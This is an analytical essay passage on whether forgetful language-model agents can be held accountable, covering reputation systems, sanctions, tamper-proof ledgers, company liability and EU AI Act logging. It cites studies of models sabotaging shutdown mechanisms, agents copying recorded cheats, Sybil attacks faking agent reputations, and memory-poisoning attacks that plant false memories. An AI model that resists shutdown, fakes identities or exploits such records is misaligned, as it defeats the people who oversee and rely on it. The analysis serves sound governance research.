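A week after the first refund dispute, the shop's agent promises another customer 400 euros although the limit is 200, and the log records the promise. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, the agent should be able to face consequences. If a human clerk had made the promise, the manager could warn them and expect more care the next day, but the agent starts its next session with no memory of the promise or any warning.

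Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation and similar sanctions therefore can't keep language-model agents honest. They focus mainly on agents that meet as strangers, as when the shop's agent wants to buy spare parts from a supplier's agent it has never dealt with. Their title compares language-model agents to people with dissociative identity disorder, who have several personality states with memory gaps between them. Courts have never agreed on which state should answer for an act.

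### What a reputation depends on

A reputation has two functions in their account. It gives strangers information about past behaviour, and it punishes bad behaviour, because an agent with a poor record loses business. They name four features of language-model agents that interfere with this:

- An agent has no boundary, because its operator can replace the model, instructions, tools or memory one at a time while the name stays the same.
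- It has no consistency, because a different prompt or a long conversation can change its character.
- It has no persistence, because its weights don't change as it works and its operator can detach its memory.
- It has no uniqueness, because operators can copy, delete and restart it at almost no cost.

They then match these features to eight preconditions for a working reputation system:

| Precondition | What it requires | What breaks it |
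|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The rated agent is still the same one when somebody uses the rating | No boundary, no uniqueness |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | No boundary, no uniqueness |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | No consistency, no boundary |
| Iteration | The same parties keep interacting | No consistency, no boundary |
| Observability | Others can see or find out what the agent did | No consistency, no boundary |
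| Memory | The agent and the community both remember | No persistence, no uniqueness |
| Sanction sensitivity | A bad reputation costs the agent something and changes its conduct | No persistence, no uniqueness |
| Social learning | Others learn from seeing an offender punished | No persistence, no uniqueness |

Forgetting mostly affects the last three rows, which concern punishment. It does much less to weaken reputation as a source of information. Suppose the supplier's agent sent the wrong part in one order out of ten last month. If nobody has changed its model, instructions or tools, it will probably do about as badly this month, because it can't learn from the complaints. Its record therefore helps customers predict how it will perform, just as reviews help people choose a dishwasher.

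Hu and colleagues answer a similar objection by pointing out that products are materially stable and have manufacturers who are liable for defects, while an operator can change an agent without telling anyone. That is a good reply, but it identifies silent changes as the problem, not forgetting. Their remedy for such changes, configuration binding, cryptographically ties an agent's identity to its model, prompt, tools and memory, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the reputation. They acknowledge that it is hard to decide how small a change should count. If every new note in memory counts, the supplier's agent loses its reputation after each order, but if notes don't count, someone can alter its behaviour through them.

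The row on social learning also seems too pessimistic. Hu and colleagues argue that agents can't learn from what happens to others because each works in its own context window. But in Vaid's experiments, agents readily copied cheats that a shared file recorded as accepted, so records can spread lessons, including bad ones, between agents.

### When does honesty pay?

Hu and colleagues also use a result by the biologists Nowak and Sigmund about when people help strangers who will never repay them directly. Helping can still pay if others hear about it and help in return. The standard model is the donation game, in which a helper pays a cost $c$ to give a partner a larger benefit $b$. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* gives the payoffs for a pair in which each player decides whether to help:

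| | Partner helps | Partner doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| You help | $b-c$ | $-c$ |
| You don't help | $b$ | $0$ |

Suppose agents from different firms can trace lost parcels for each other. A search costs the helper 2 euros and saves the partner 5. Honest agents help everyone except partners they know to be cheats, and cheats never help. Let $q$ be the probability that an agent knows its partner's reputation, as in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*. When nearly everyone is honest, an honest agent earns $b-c$ per meeting. A cheat earns $b$ if the partner doesn't know its record and nothing otherwise, which averages $(1-q)b$. Honesty therefore pays better when

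$b-c > (1-q)\,b, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad q > \frac{c}{b}$

Here the threshold is 40%. If agents know their partner's reputation 70% of the time, an honest agent earns 3 euros per meeting and a cheat earns 1.50. If they know it only 20% of the time, the cheat earns 4 euros, more than the honest agent.

New names lower $q$. Suppose partners would recognise the cheat 70% of the time under its old name, but it uses a new one in half of its meetings. They then recognise it only 35% of the time, and it earns 3.25 euros, slightly more than an honest agent. If it takes a new name for every meeting, at a price $k$, it earns $b-k$ each time. This is more than the honest agent's $b-c$ whenever $k<c$. To deter this, a new name has to cost more than the 2 euros the cheat saves by not helping.

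The other agents could refuse to help anyone without a record, but then honest newcomers would also get no help until they had done enough favours for others. Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Friedman and Resnick that when agents can freely take new names, no stable arrangement does better than making newcomers do such favours first.

The threshold also assumes that nobody makes mistakes. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that in later models, errors make cooperation unstable if a reputation records only whether an agent helped. Such a record gives an agent that refused to help a known cheat the same mark as the cheat. A useful rating of the supplier's agent would therefore have to include the reason for a refusal.

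### What a false reputation costs

New names are very easy to get. ERC-8004 is a standard for public blockchain registries where agents register an identity and clients rate them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, when the registries listed more than 170,000 agents. It also looked for Sybil attacks, in which a group of reviewers appeared to be one party with many identities.

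| Blockchain | Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents left without valid ratings once these are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | $0.055 | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | $0.0042 | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | $0.0027 | 90.6% | 86.8% |

The registry prevents owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still rate them from a second account. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent could register many identities that vouch for each other, so that it looks like a popular supplier with independent customers. Each identity in this registry is a transferable token, so an owner can also sell it.

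Some flagged reviewers may be genuine. *AgentValve* (2026) says the flags come from an analysis of which accounts first received money from the same source, and it calls the results candidate campaigns. A company that opens accounts for its real customers might look similar. Even so, the shop's agent would be unwise to prepay a supplier because of the supplier's score in such a registry.

Hu and colleagues describe other ways to get around a reputation. An operator can keep a trusted name and replace the agent behind it, or modify a copy of a trusted agent, which then benefits from the resemblance. An agent can also complete thousands of tiny transactions in a few hours and then cheat on a large one, without changing its name. Hu and colleagues also cite a proof that no useful reputation system can resist fake identities if it treats all identities alike.

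That proof doesn't rule out systems that treat them differently. In *AgentValve*'s design, honest agents limit how much they risk on other parts of the network, and a cheat can't raise that limit by inventing more identities. For the shop, this could mean the agent prepays an unknown supplier at most 20 euros, whatever the supplier's score.

### What does a sanction have to change?

Even if the supplier's agent had a unique and permanent name, a sanction might have no effect on it. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability*, call the missing property consequence reception. A system has it if a sanction durably changes whatever produces the system's future actions. They use "pain" for the corrective signal, without deciding whether a machine could suffer, and "body" for anything that meets four conditions:

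- Boundary means that there is a definite entity for the sanction to affect.
- Accumulation means that the effects of sanctions build up in one lasting place.
- Consolidation means that a single sanction turns into a durable change.
- Response means that this change actually influences later actions.

They argue that current agents fail all four. Telling an agent in its prompt that it has been punished may lead it to write an apology, but its weights stay the same and the effect lasts only as long as that sentence stays in the prompt. They compare this to patients with a certain kind of brain damage who can explain which choices in a card game are harmful but keep making them.

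Each of the usual justifications for punishment needs some of these conditions:

| Purpose | What the punishment is meant to do | Conditions it needs, according to Hu and Rong |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The prospect of it changes a decision | All four |
| Rehabilitation | It improves the offender | All four |
| Retribution | The offender bears what it deserves | At least boundary and accumulation |
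| Incapacitation | It stops the offender from doing further harm | Boundary, accumulation and response; outsiders can enforce it |

### Do sanctions deter agents that can read them?

Deterrence depends less on memory than this table suggests. An agent has to know about a possible sanction when it decides what to do, but the harness can supply that information in every session, as the notices in the simulated market did. The agent must also have a reason to avoid the sanction. If its only instruction is to satisfy the current customer, losing its refund tool tomorrow doesn't affect that goal.

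Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested this in a simulated town of ten agents running on a Grok model. The agents could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate and rob each other and burn down buildings. Intimidating someone earned an agent 80 points of Influence, which raised its pay, but the agent lost 210 points if the intimidation was reported and proven. In one condition, proof depended on witnesses, and the chance that a report was proven came from Australian crime statistics. In the other, software looked up the crime in a signed record of every action. Each condition had five runs of two simulated days.

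| | Proof by witnesses | Proof by signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Crimes by agents other than the main offender | 28 | 11 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Proven reports | 21 | 36 |

The main offender, an agent called Anchor, committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Anchor could read its sanctions, so ignorance doesn't explain its behaviour. Its profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than a drawback.

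The sanction was also too small. Victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so even with certain proof, the expected penalty for intimidating someone was 0.33 × 210, or about 69 points, for a gain of 80. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that crime was therefore profitable. To make it unprofitable, the penalty would have had to exceed about 242 points, or nearly 500 with proof by witnesses. Even with a perfect memory, an agent whose only goal was Influence would therefore have kept offending.

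The other agents committed fewer crimes when proof was certain, which fits the idea that a visible threat can deter agents that nobody has punished yet. But these agents also read in their instructions that a reported crime "is always proven", which may have had its own effect. The experiment didn't compare agents that remembered their sanctions with agents that didn't, so it can't show how much forgetting matters.

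Making agents care more about sanctions is also risky. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that an agent that values its own money could come into conflict with the people it works for, and an agent that values its freedom might resist being shut down. Blocking payments seems safer for the shop than relying on the agent's fear of losing something.

Letting agents punish each other can fail too. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), a preliminary study, uncooperative strategies spread less when punishment reduced the target's payoff by much more than the punisher's. But in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents contributed less to a common pool once they could punish each other. At three model sizes, between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, agents that contributed more also received more punishment. Calling the punishment a "fee" or "deduction"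 didn't solve the problem. These are small models, and larger ones may choose their targets better.

### Reform, desert and restriction

An agent can be rehabilitated if that only means it behaves better afterwards. The manager can correct an instruction or add a reviewed lesson to shared memory, and the developer can retrain the model, as Cursor did when Composer learned to make broken tool calls. Hu and colleagues object that retraining is a technical process that operators perform, not moral growth. They are right, but a customer who wants correct promises doesn't need the agent to grow morally. Their objection does show that the improvement comes from people who study the mistake, and that punishing the agent adds nothing to it.

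Retribution is the hardest aim of punishment to apply here. Hu and colleagues say it requires somebody who can suffer, while Hu and Rong leave that question open and ask that whoever acted also bears the penalty. Neither version fits the shop's agent well, because the session that promised 400 euros is over and thousands of other sessions with the same weights played no part in the promise. A ledger can show which configuration made the promise, but it can't make anyone deserve punishment. Hu and colleagues cite a survey of 3,559 people who wanted to punish AI systems for causing harm, while recognising that this would achieve neither deterrence nor retribution.

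The two papers treat incapacitation differently, though they share two authors. Hu and colleagues call it futile because somebody can delete an agent and start an identical one within seconds. Hu and Rong accept that it can work without much lasting change in the offender, because others can enforce the restriction from outside.

Whether a restriction stops an agent that returns as a copy with a new name depends on how the restriction works. If a shop keeps a list of banned agents, the new name won't be on it. But if the payment software refuses every agent without a current permission, the copy can't pay for anything, even if the software doesn't recognise it and it doesn't remember what it did. This is easy to arrange within one company, where the manager decides who gets permission. In an open market, where traders want to deal with strangers, such a rule also excludes honest newcomers.

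In the simulated town, software that refused every criminal act kept crime at zero in all eight runs that used it and blocked 124 attempts. Anchor kept trying despite the refusals and made 109 of those attempts. In another run, the software allowed a limited number of crimes of each type, and agents switched to punching once they had used up their allowance for intimidation. If the shop restricts only refunds, its agent could similarly start promising vouchers.

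### Can a ledger accumulate the consequences?

Hu and Rong look for lasting change in the model's weights. The strongest reply is that the agent's actions also depend on the harness, the ledger and the enforcement layer, which persist after a session ends.

Suppose the manager sets up a schedule of penalties for breaking refund rules. After one breach, the ledger records a warning, which the harness loads into every later session. After two, the agent's refund limit falls to 100 euros, and after three, a person has to approve each refund. When a session on Friday starts with two breaches on record, the payment software refuses any refund above 100 euros.

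The system meets the four conditions reasonably well. The agent's account provides a boundary, breaches accumulate in the ledger, each entry lasts until someone with authority replaces it, and the lower limit changes which payments go out. No session has learned anything, and Perrier and Bennett would say the warning is just more context, but the lower limit applies however the model responds to the warning.

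*Deliberative Curation* (2026) sets out rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. To handle agents without memory, the rules let agents and their operators look up any sanctions against them, and make them responsible for doing so before they take part. The rules combine deterrence with technical restrictions because some agents won't respond to threats. They also treat broken agents differently from misbehaving ones. A broken agent goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue. If its operator repairs it in time, the episode doesn't count towards harsher sanctions.

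Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that society can sanction an AI agent without first settling what it is or whether it is conscious, provided that it has a stable "address". They compare this to maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach. A court could likewise seize an agent's money or order its software to stop. Their argument concerns long-running agents that keep state, so a ledger that gives a resetting agent a lasting record and account would make it more like those agents.

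### What if someone wipes, edits or swaps the record?

Hu and colleagues anticipate the argument that external memory could make up for the agent's forgetting. They reply that such a memory is "someone else's database", because an operator can wipe it, overwrite it or edit parts of it without the agent's knowledge. Outsiders can tamper with it too. The paper cites an attack that used only ordinary queries to plant false memories in agents, with a success rate of 98.2%. Somebody who wanted to free the shop's agent from its lower limit could delete the records of the two breaches, and the agent wouldn't notice on Friday that they were missing.

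If an outside auditor holds the latest hash of the ledger's hash chain, she will discover a deletion, but the agent might pay out too much before she checks. To prevent this, the payment software has to verify the chain before it pays, and must refuse payment if the check fails or the record is missing.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues showed that it also matters who controls the record. They divided the ten agents among three organisations, one of which cheated. In one set of runs, that organisation ran the platform and kept the only log. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and filed false reports against others. In the other set, each organisation checked every action on a shared record, and no organisation could approve its own agents' actions.

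| | Cheating organisation keeps the log | Every organisation checks the record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 71 | 0 |
| Genuine complaints proven | 0 of 42 | No crimes to report |
| False reports proven | 55 of 55 | 0 of 55 |

With an honest host, a central log worked as well as the shared record, and there were no crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that these results follow largely from the rules, and two of them designed the protocol behind the shared record. The agents also had no means of attacking the protocol. But the comparison shows that a sanction record is only as reliable as the party that can rewrite it. When the software signed every action but nobody used the signatures, none of the three runs was stable.

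Swapping is harder to prevent than wiping or editing. The shop could leave the ledger untouched, close the agent's account and open a new one with the same model and a clean record, and every hash would still verify. A customer could detect this only if the sanctions applied to the shop as well, or if an outside body issued the accounts and linked them to their owner. If the shop instead puts a new model behind the old account, the lower limit stays in place but may not suit the new model.

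Protected records therefore answer the objection where whoever might tamper with them doesn't control the checks. Inside the shop, the manager can restrict an agent that remembers nothing, and the agent can't lift the restriction. But the shop could lift it, so customers and suppliers need some leverage over the shop.

### Does more memory make agents cooperate?

If forgetting were the main obstacle to reputation, agents should cooperate more when they can see more of the past. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested this with seven language models in four games where each player gains by being selfish but all do better if everyone cooperates. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds and saw between 0 and 80 of the previous ones. The table shows how often they cooperated in some of the games:

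| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, common pool | 3.8% | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4% | 51.2% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, common pool | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

Most models rarely cooperated without memory, and a little memory usually helped a lot. Longer histories then reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, while in the other 10 it stayed at 95% or more. Liu and colleagues suggest that one selfish move provokes retaliation, and that both moves remain visible for many rounds, making further retaliation seem justified. When agents with long and short histories played each other, those with long histories cooperated less.

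The researchers checked whether the length or the content of the history was responsible by keeping it at 80 rounds but replacing 78 of them with invented rounds in which everyone cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. This supports their explanation, but it also illustrates Hu and colleagues' fear that whoever edits the record can make an agent trust its partner, whether or not the partner deserves it.

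Models with long memories could still cooperate. Training one small model on examples of forward-looking reasoning raised its cooperation rate with 80 rounds of history by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game. Having models write out their reasoning often reduced cooperation, perhaps because they used the space to list old grievances. In one game with 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it answered directly, but only 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first.

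These agents kept meeting the same partner, whereas reputation is meant for strangers. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, play similar games under different arrangements. They scored the results on a scale from 0%, where everyone is selfish, to 100%, where everyone cooperates:

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| One-off game, no history | 7% |
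| New partners, with their records and those of their earlier partners | 23% |
| New partners, with only their own records | 32% |
| Same partner every round | 59% |
| A mediator that agents can let decide for them | 70% |
| Binding contracts with payments between agents | 80% |

Reputation helped, but much less than it could in theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating cost an agent 1 point and gave its partner 2, so the threshold $c/b$ was 0.5. Agents always saw their partner's last three rounds, and the chance of another round was 80%. That was enough to make cooperation rational as long as others cooperated too. But selfishness was also rational if everyone else was selfish, and meeting the threshold doesn't determine which outcome a group reaches. More information again made matters worse. Adding records of a partner's earlier partners lowered the score, and in the prisoner's dilemma,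 reputation worked better with shorter histories.

In Zhu, Lin and colleagues' *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), reputation was far more effective. Agents played the donation game with partners they would never meet again. Without public information, six of eight models never helped, and the other two helped 8% and 36% of the time. When recipients could post public comments about donors, all eight models helped at least 60% of the time, and one always helped. Agents gradually stopped helping an agent that never helped others. Most models also did better than a pair of cheating agents that praised each other and slandered the rest.

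Zhu and colleagues found that comments, which included a judgement, generally worked better than a simple good or bad mark. Tewolde and colleagues' agents saw a list of moves and had to interpret it themselves, which may be why they cooperated less than Zhu and colleagues' agents, though the games and most of the models also differed. When the number of rounds was fixed in advance, so that reputation eventually stopped mattering, most reasoning models continued to act selfishly despite the comments.

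None of these tests let a cheat return under a new name, and neither did *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025). In that study, agents with a reputation system kept cooperating and isolated those that didn't, while cooperation collapsed without the system. Hu and colleagues respond that the system works because its agents have persistent identities and stable configurations. So they accept that reputation can work among language-model agents under those conditions, and the dispute is about whether an open market can provide them.

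These results favour a short record with a judgement over a complete history when the shop deals with suppliers it already knows. Its agent could load an entry like "two late deliveries, both settled; prepay at most 100 euros" and leave the angry messages from March in the log.

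## Who answers for the agent's actions?

The shop's agent promised the customer 400 euros, twice the limit, and she still wants the money. Restricting the agent won't compensate her, and she can't sue a session that has ended. She could claim from the shop or, if the law provided for one, from a separate legal entity that holds money for the agent. Some scholars would also consider making the agent itself answerable.

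### The company behind the chatbot

In practice she would go to the shop, and a Canadian ruling suggests she could have a good case. Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website suggested that passengers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare retroactively. Employees later told Moffatt that the airline didn't allow this, and Moffatt claimed the 880-dollar difference. Business Law Today reports that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. It still refused to pay.

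Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. It also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal answered that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman 2024). The tribunal said that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

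The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt 812.02 dollars. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* lists the five elements: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, it gave misleading information, it did so negligently, Moffatt relied on the information, and this caused a loss. None of them depends on what the chatbot remembered. The shop's customer would also have to show a loss, such as buying a replacement dishwasher because she was counting on the 400 euros. If the promise didn't change what she did, she would need another legal ground, such as a binding agreement. Courts elsewhere may apply different rules.

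The best argument for holding the company responsible is that, unlike the agent, it will still exist next year, has money, and can change the system. Hu and Rong accept that a person or company meets all four of their conditions for a sanction to have a lasting effect. Air Canada's promise to update its chatbot is a small example of the change a complaint to a company can bring about.

### Blame without control

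They object that the sanction falls on someone who didn't make the decision. They use Madeleine Clare Elish's (2019) term for a person in this position, a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that crumples to absorb the force of a crash, a person close to a machine absorbs the blame for failures they couldn't meaningfully control.

The main example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test vehicle hit in Arizona in 2018. The vehicle detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. Uber had disabled the emergency braking to prevent erratic behaviour during tests. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, while Uber faced no criminal liability. The driver had some control, since her job was to watch the road, but other people had decided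 to disable the emergency braking.

Hu and Rong see the same pattern in the Air Canada case, because the airline couldn't intervene while the chatbot invented a policy. This comparison is much weaker, because the tribunal heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and the airline chose to put it on the website, could have tested it and could have honoured its answer. A company that controls a system in advance can be answerable for what it says without controlling each sentence. Elish's warning applies better to individual employees, such as a manager whom the shop blames for chats she never saw.

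Until agents exist that sanctions can change, Hu and Rong would allow high-stakes uses only under a human principal who meets three conditions:

- Meaningful control means that the principal can intervene in the agent's decisions as they happen, at a pace that matches the agent's.
- Proportional liability means that the principal's liability depends on how much control they actually have, whatever their job title.
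- Authority to constrain or terminate means that the principal can always stop the agent, and nobody can take this power away.

Suppose the agent handles 400 refund chats a day and the manager has time to read 20. She doesn't have meaningful control over the other 380. The shop could give her more control without hiring anyone by making the software hold every offer above 200 euros until she approves it. If there are 15 such offers a day, she can review each one properly, and it becomes fair to ask her why she approved it.

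Under proportional liability, a shop could reduce its liability by supervising its agent less. Hu and Rong partly prevent this by ruling out high-stakes agents that nobody can control. The customer also shouldn't get back only 5% of her money just because the manager read 5% of the chats. It seems fairer for the shop to compensate her in full, then divide the cost with its suppliers and staff according to how much control each had.

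If an outside company runs the software, the shop's contract has to let the shop halt the agent and any pending payments at any time.

### A company run by AI agents

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) agree in *How to Count AIs* that the law must be able to link every action of an AI agent to a human, which they call thin identity, but they argue that this isn't enough. In their opening scenario, set in 2030, a user lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and the user barely knew about any of this.

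Even when investigators find the responsible human, that person may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even a careful owner can't foresee or check every decision an agent makes. Arbel and colleagues compare the agent to a shop employee who attacks people. They argue that holding only the employer liable would be perverse, because the employee knows about the planned attack and can most easily refrain. They conclude that the law must also be able to put pressure on the AI systems themselves. That requires thick identity, which means knowing which collections of AI systems pursue the same goals, so that a penalty reaches the right collection.

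One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and a public record would name its owners. An AI manager would hold a secret master key and use it to issue tokens, which are digital permissions with narrower powers. In a shop, for example, one session of an agent might get a token for refunds of up to 200 euros. The payment provider would check the token's signature and limits without needing to know whether this was the same agent as yesterday. An investigator could later trace the payment through the token and the master key to the owner.

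This suits an agent that resets, because the A-corp, its money and its debts remain when a session ends. Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to behave well out of self-interest. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve any goal, so they expect the systems in charge to avoid fines and share control only with systems they trust. A-corps that waste their resources would run out of computing power and disappear.

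Hu and Rong object that a fine takes money from the A-corp but leaves the models inside it unchanged, so the market improves when badly run A-corps go bankrupt, but the models don't. They also suspect that an AI system may have goals of its own and would then abandon the A-corp when convenient. They cite more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, one of them up to 97% of the time. These trials are weak evidence that models would abandon a company's assets to save themselves, because the models were trying to finish an assigned task. The objection that fines leave models unchanged is stronger, although a harness could load the A-corp's balance and recent fines into every session, as the simulated market did with its notices.

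Limited liability can weaken an owner's incentive to prevent harm. Arbel and colleagues would let owners risk only what they have put into the A-corp, as in most companies. Suppose an A-corp holds 5,000 euros and has a 2% chance per year of causing 50,000 euros of damage. Society's expected loss is 1,000 euros a year, but the owner's is only 100. A safeguard that costs 500 euros and removes the risk would be worth buying for society, but the owner would save money by not buying it. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already hold owners personally liable when a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud. They would also accept wider liability if experience showed it was needed.

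The token system could leave the shop's customer worse off. An act without a valid certificate wouldn't legally be the A-corp's act. If the session's token allowed offers only up to 200 euros, the A-corp might owe her nothing for a promise of 400, and she would need a claim against the shop, which is what she has now. Few customers would think to check a token during a chat. For a single shop with a known address and a bank account, an A-corp adds little, and it could let the shop blame a "separate legal entity", much as Air Canada tried to. The proposal makes more sense where agents from many owners work together and nobody can tell whose agent did what.

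An A-corp wouldn't make a dangerous system harder to shut down. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, point out that states create corporate persons and can already dissolve them. They see a harder conflict only if a future AI system qualified as a natural person, with rights the state can't simply withdraw, and they don't think current language models qualify.

### Can the agent itself be responsible?

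One traditional requirement for responsibility is that whoever answers for an act also did it. Hu and Rong trace this to John Locke, who thought the purpose of personal identity was to connect the person who acted with the person who answers. They add Derek Parfit's point that identity is one-to-one. If the harness loads Monday's chat into ten new sessions, all ten can describe a promise made in that chat as their own. They can't all be the agent that made it, and there is no good reason to pick one. Better memory therefore doesn't settle which session is responsible, and it can add more candidates.

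Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, bases responsibility on commitment instead. His argument has four steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself. People don't blame someone for harm caused during an epileptic seizure, because it expresses no commitment.
2. To commit itself, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
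3. An agent with these abilities has the kind of free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have neither ability, so they aren't responsible for anything.

Keshet compares a model with a thermometer. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty but not mistaken, because the number has meaning only for the people who read it. By contrast, a person who promises 400 euros understands that they owe the money and can later recognise that they have broken their word. In Keshet's view, randomness in a model's output doesn't make it a choice, and written reasoning only adds more tokens. He concludes that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. If he is right, even a complete record of Monday's promise wouldn't make the agent answerable for it, because the agent was never committed to it.

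The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Keshet infers it mainly from how models are built and trained. Someone who thinks meaning depends on what a system can do would reject that inference, and could add that commitment doesn't appear in a description of nerve cells firing either.

Leibo and colleagues avoid the dispute by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community assigns for practical reasons. The community can assign some of them without the rest, so an entity could be subject to sanctions but have no vote ("sanctionability without suffrage"). In 2017, New Zealand gave legal personhood to the Whanganui River without claiming that the river is conscious. Leibo and colleagues' strongest example for AI is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner's death. If the agent then causes harm, there may be no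 person to sue, but a court could still seize its money.

Keshet could accept that, because a court can seize money without blaming anyone. His argument concerns moral blame, while Leibo and colleagues want someone or something that the law can act against. The main problem with their solution is that most agents have an owner. The shop's agent has no money of its own, so a judgment against it would be worthless to the customer and would give the shop an excuse not to pay. Personhood might be useful for agents without owners, but for the others it should at most give the customer a second party to claim from.

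### What must companies log under the EU AI Act?

Any of these claims is easier to prove if somebody kept a record of the promise. The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it in its work.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Period |
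|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's whole lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs that are under its control | As long as the system's purpose requires, and at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs that are under its control | As long as the system's purpose requires, and at least six months |

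Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month retention period. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* reproduces the provider's duty to keep logs, including a rule that financial institutions keep them with the documents financial law already requires.

None of the three duties applies yet. Amendments in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the wording of these articles alone but postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

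- From 2 December 2027, the rules apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The original date was 2 August 2027.

The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, contains two further limits. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear how this applies to an agent whose memory changes every day while its design stays the same. The European Commission can also limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for AI in some regulated products if product law already offers equivalent protection.

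The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so the Act wouldn't require the shop to log the agent's promises. If the shop used an agent to decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, the duties would probably apply.

Even then, the articles would cover only part of what this agent needs, because they concern events that the system records automatically. Reading a lesson from shared memory is such an event, and the provider may have to log it if it helps to identify risks. But the lesson itself is stored content. If the log contains "lesson 42 loaded" and somebody has since rewritten lesson 42, the shop can't tell what the agent read, even though it kept the log. A decision ledger fits the articles even less well, since the manager makes many of its entries herself. Nothing in the three articles expressly requires a company to keep old versions of a lesson or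 show which decision replaced another.

Six months may also be too short. If the customer complains after eight months, a shop that kept the chat only for the minimum period will have deleted it, although the promise may still be binding. The shop should keep the ledger entry and the records behind it for as long as somebody can make a claim, subject to data-protection law.

The words "under its control" leave another gap. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 12 logging recordkeeping deployer obligations* notes that the provider of a cloud service often holds the logs, and a deployer without access can't keep them. A third company might host the memory. The shop's contracts should therefore give the shop a copy of both the logs and the memory.

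Under the amendments, the AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising AI, can order companies to retain all data and documents it considers necessary to check compliance, which is broad enough to include a ledger or a memory store. But the power covers only certain systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model and those that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. An order also can't recover a version that was overwritten before the order was issued.

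### Tracing one broken promise

Suppose the shop pays its customer and then wants to know who should bear the cost. The model provider trained the model. A software operator runs the harness and the payment checks under contract. The manager sets the refund rules, and a memory maintainer at a consulting firm reviews the shared lessons. The same promise of 400 euros could have come from any of them:

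| What the records show | Who should answer to the shop | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
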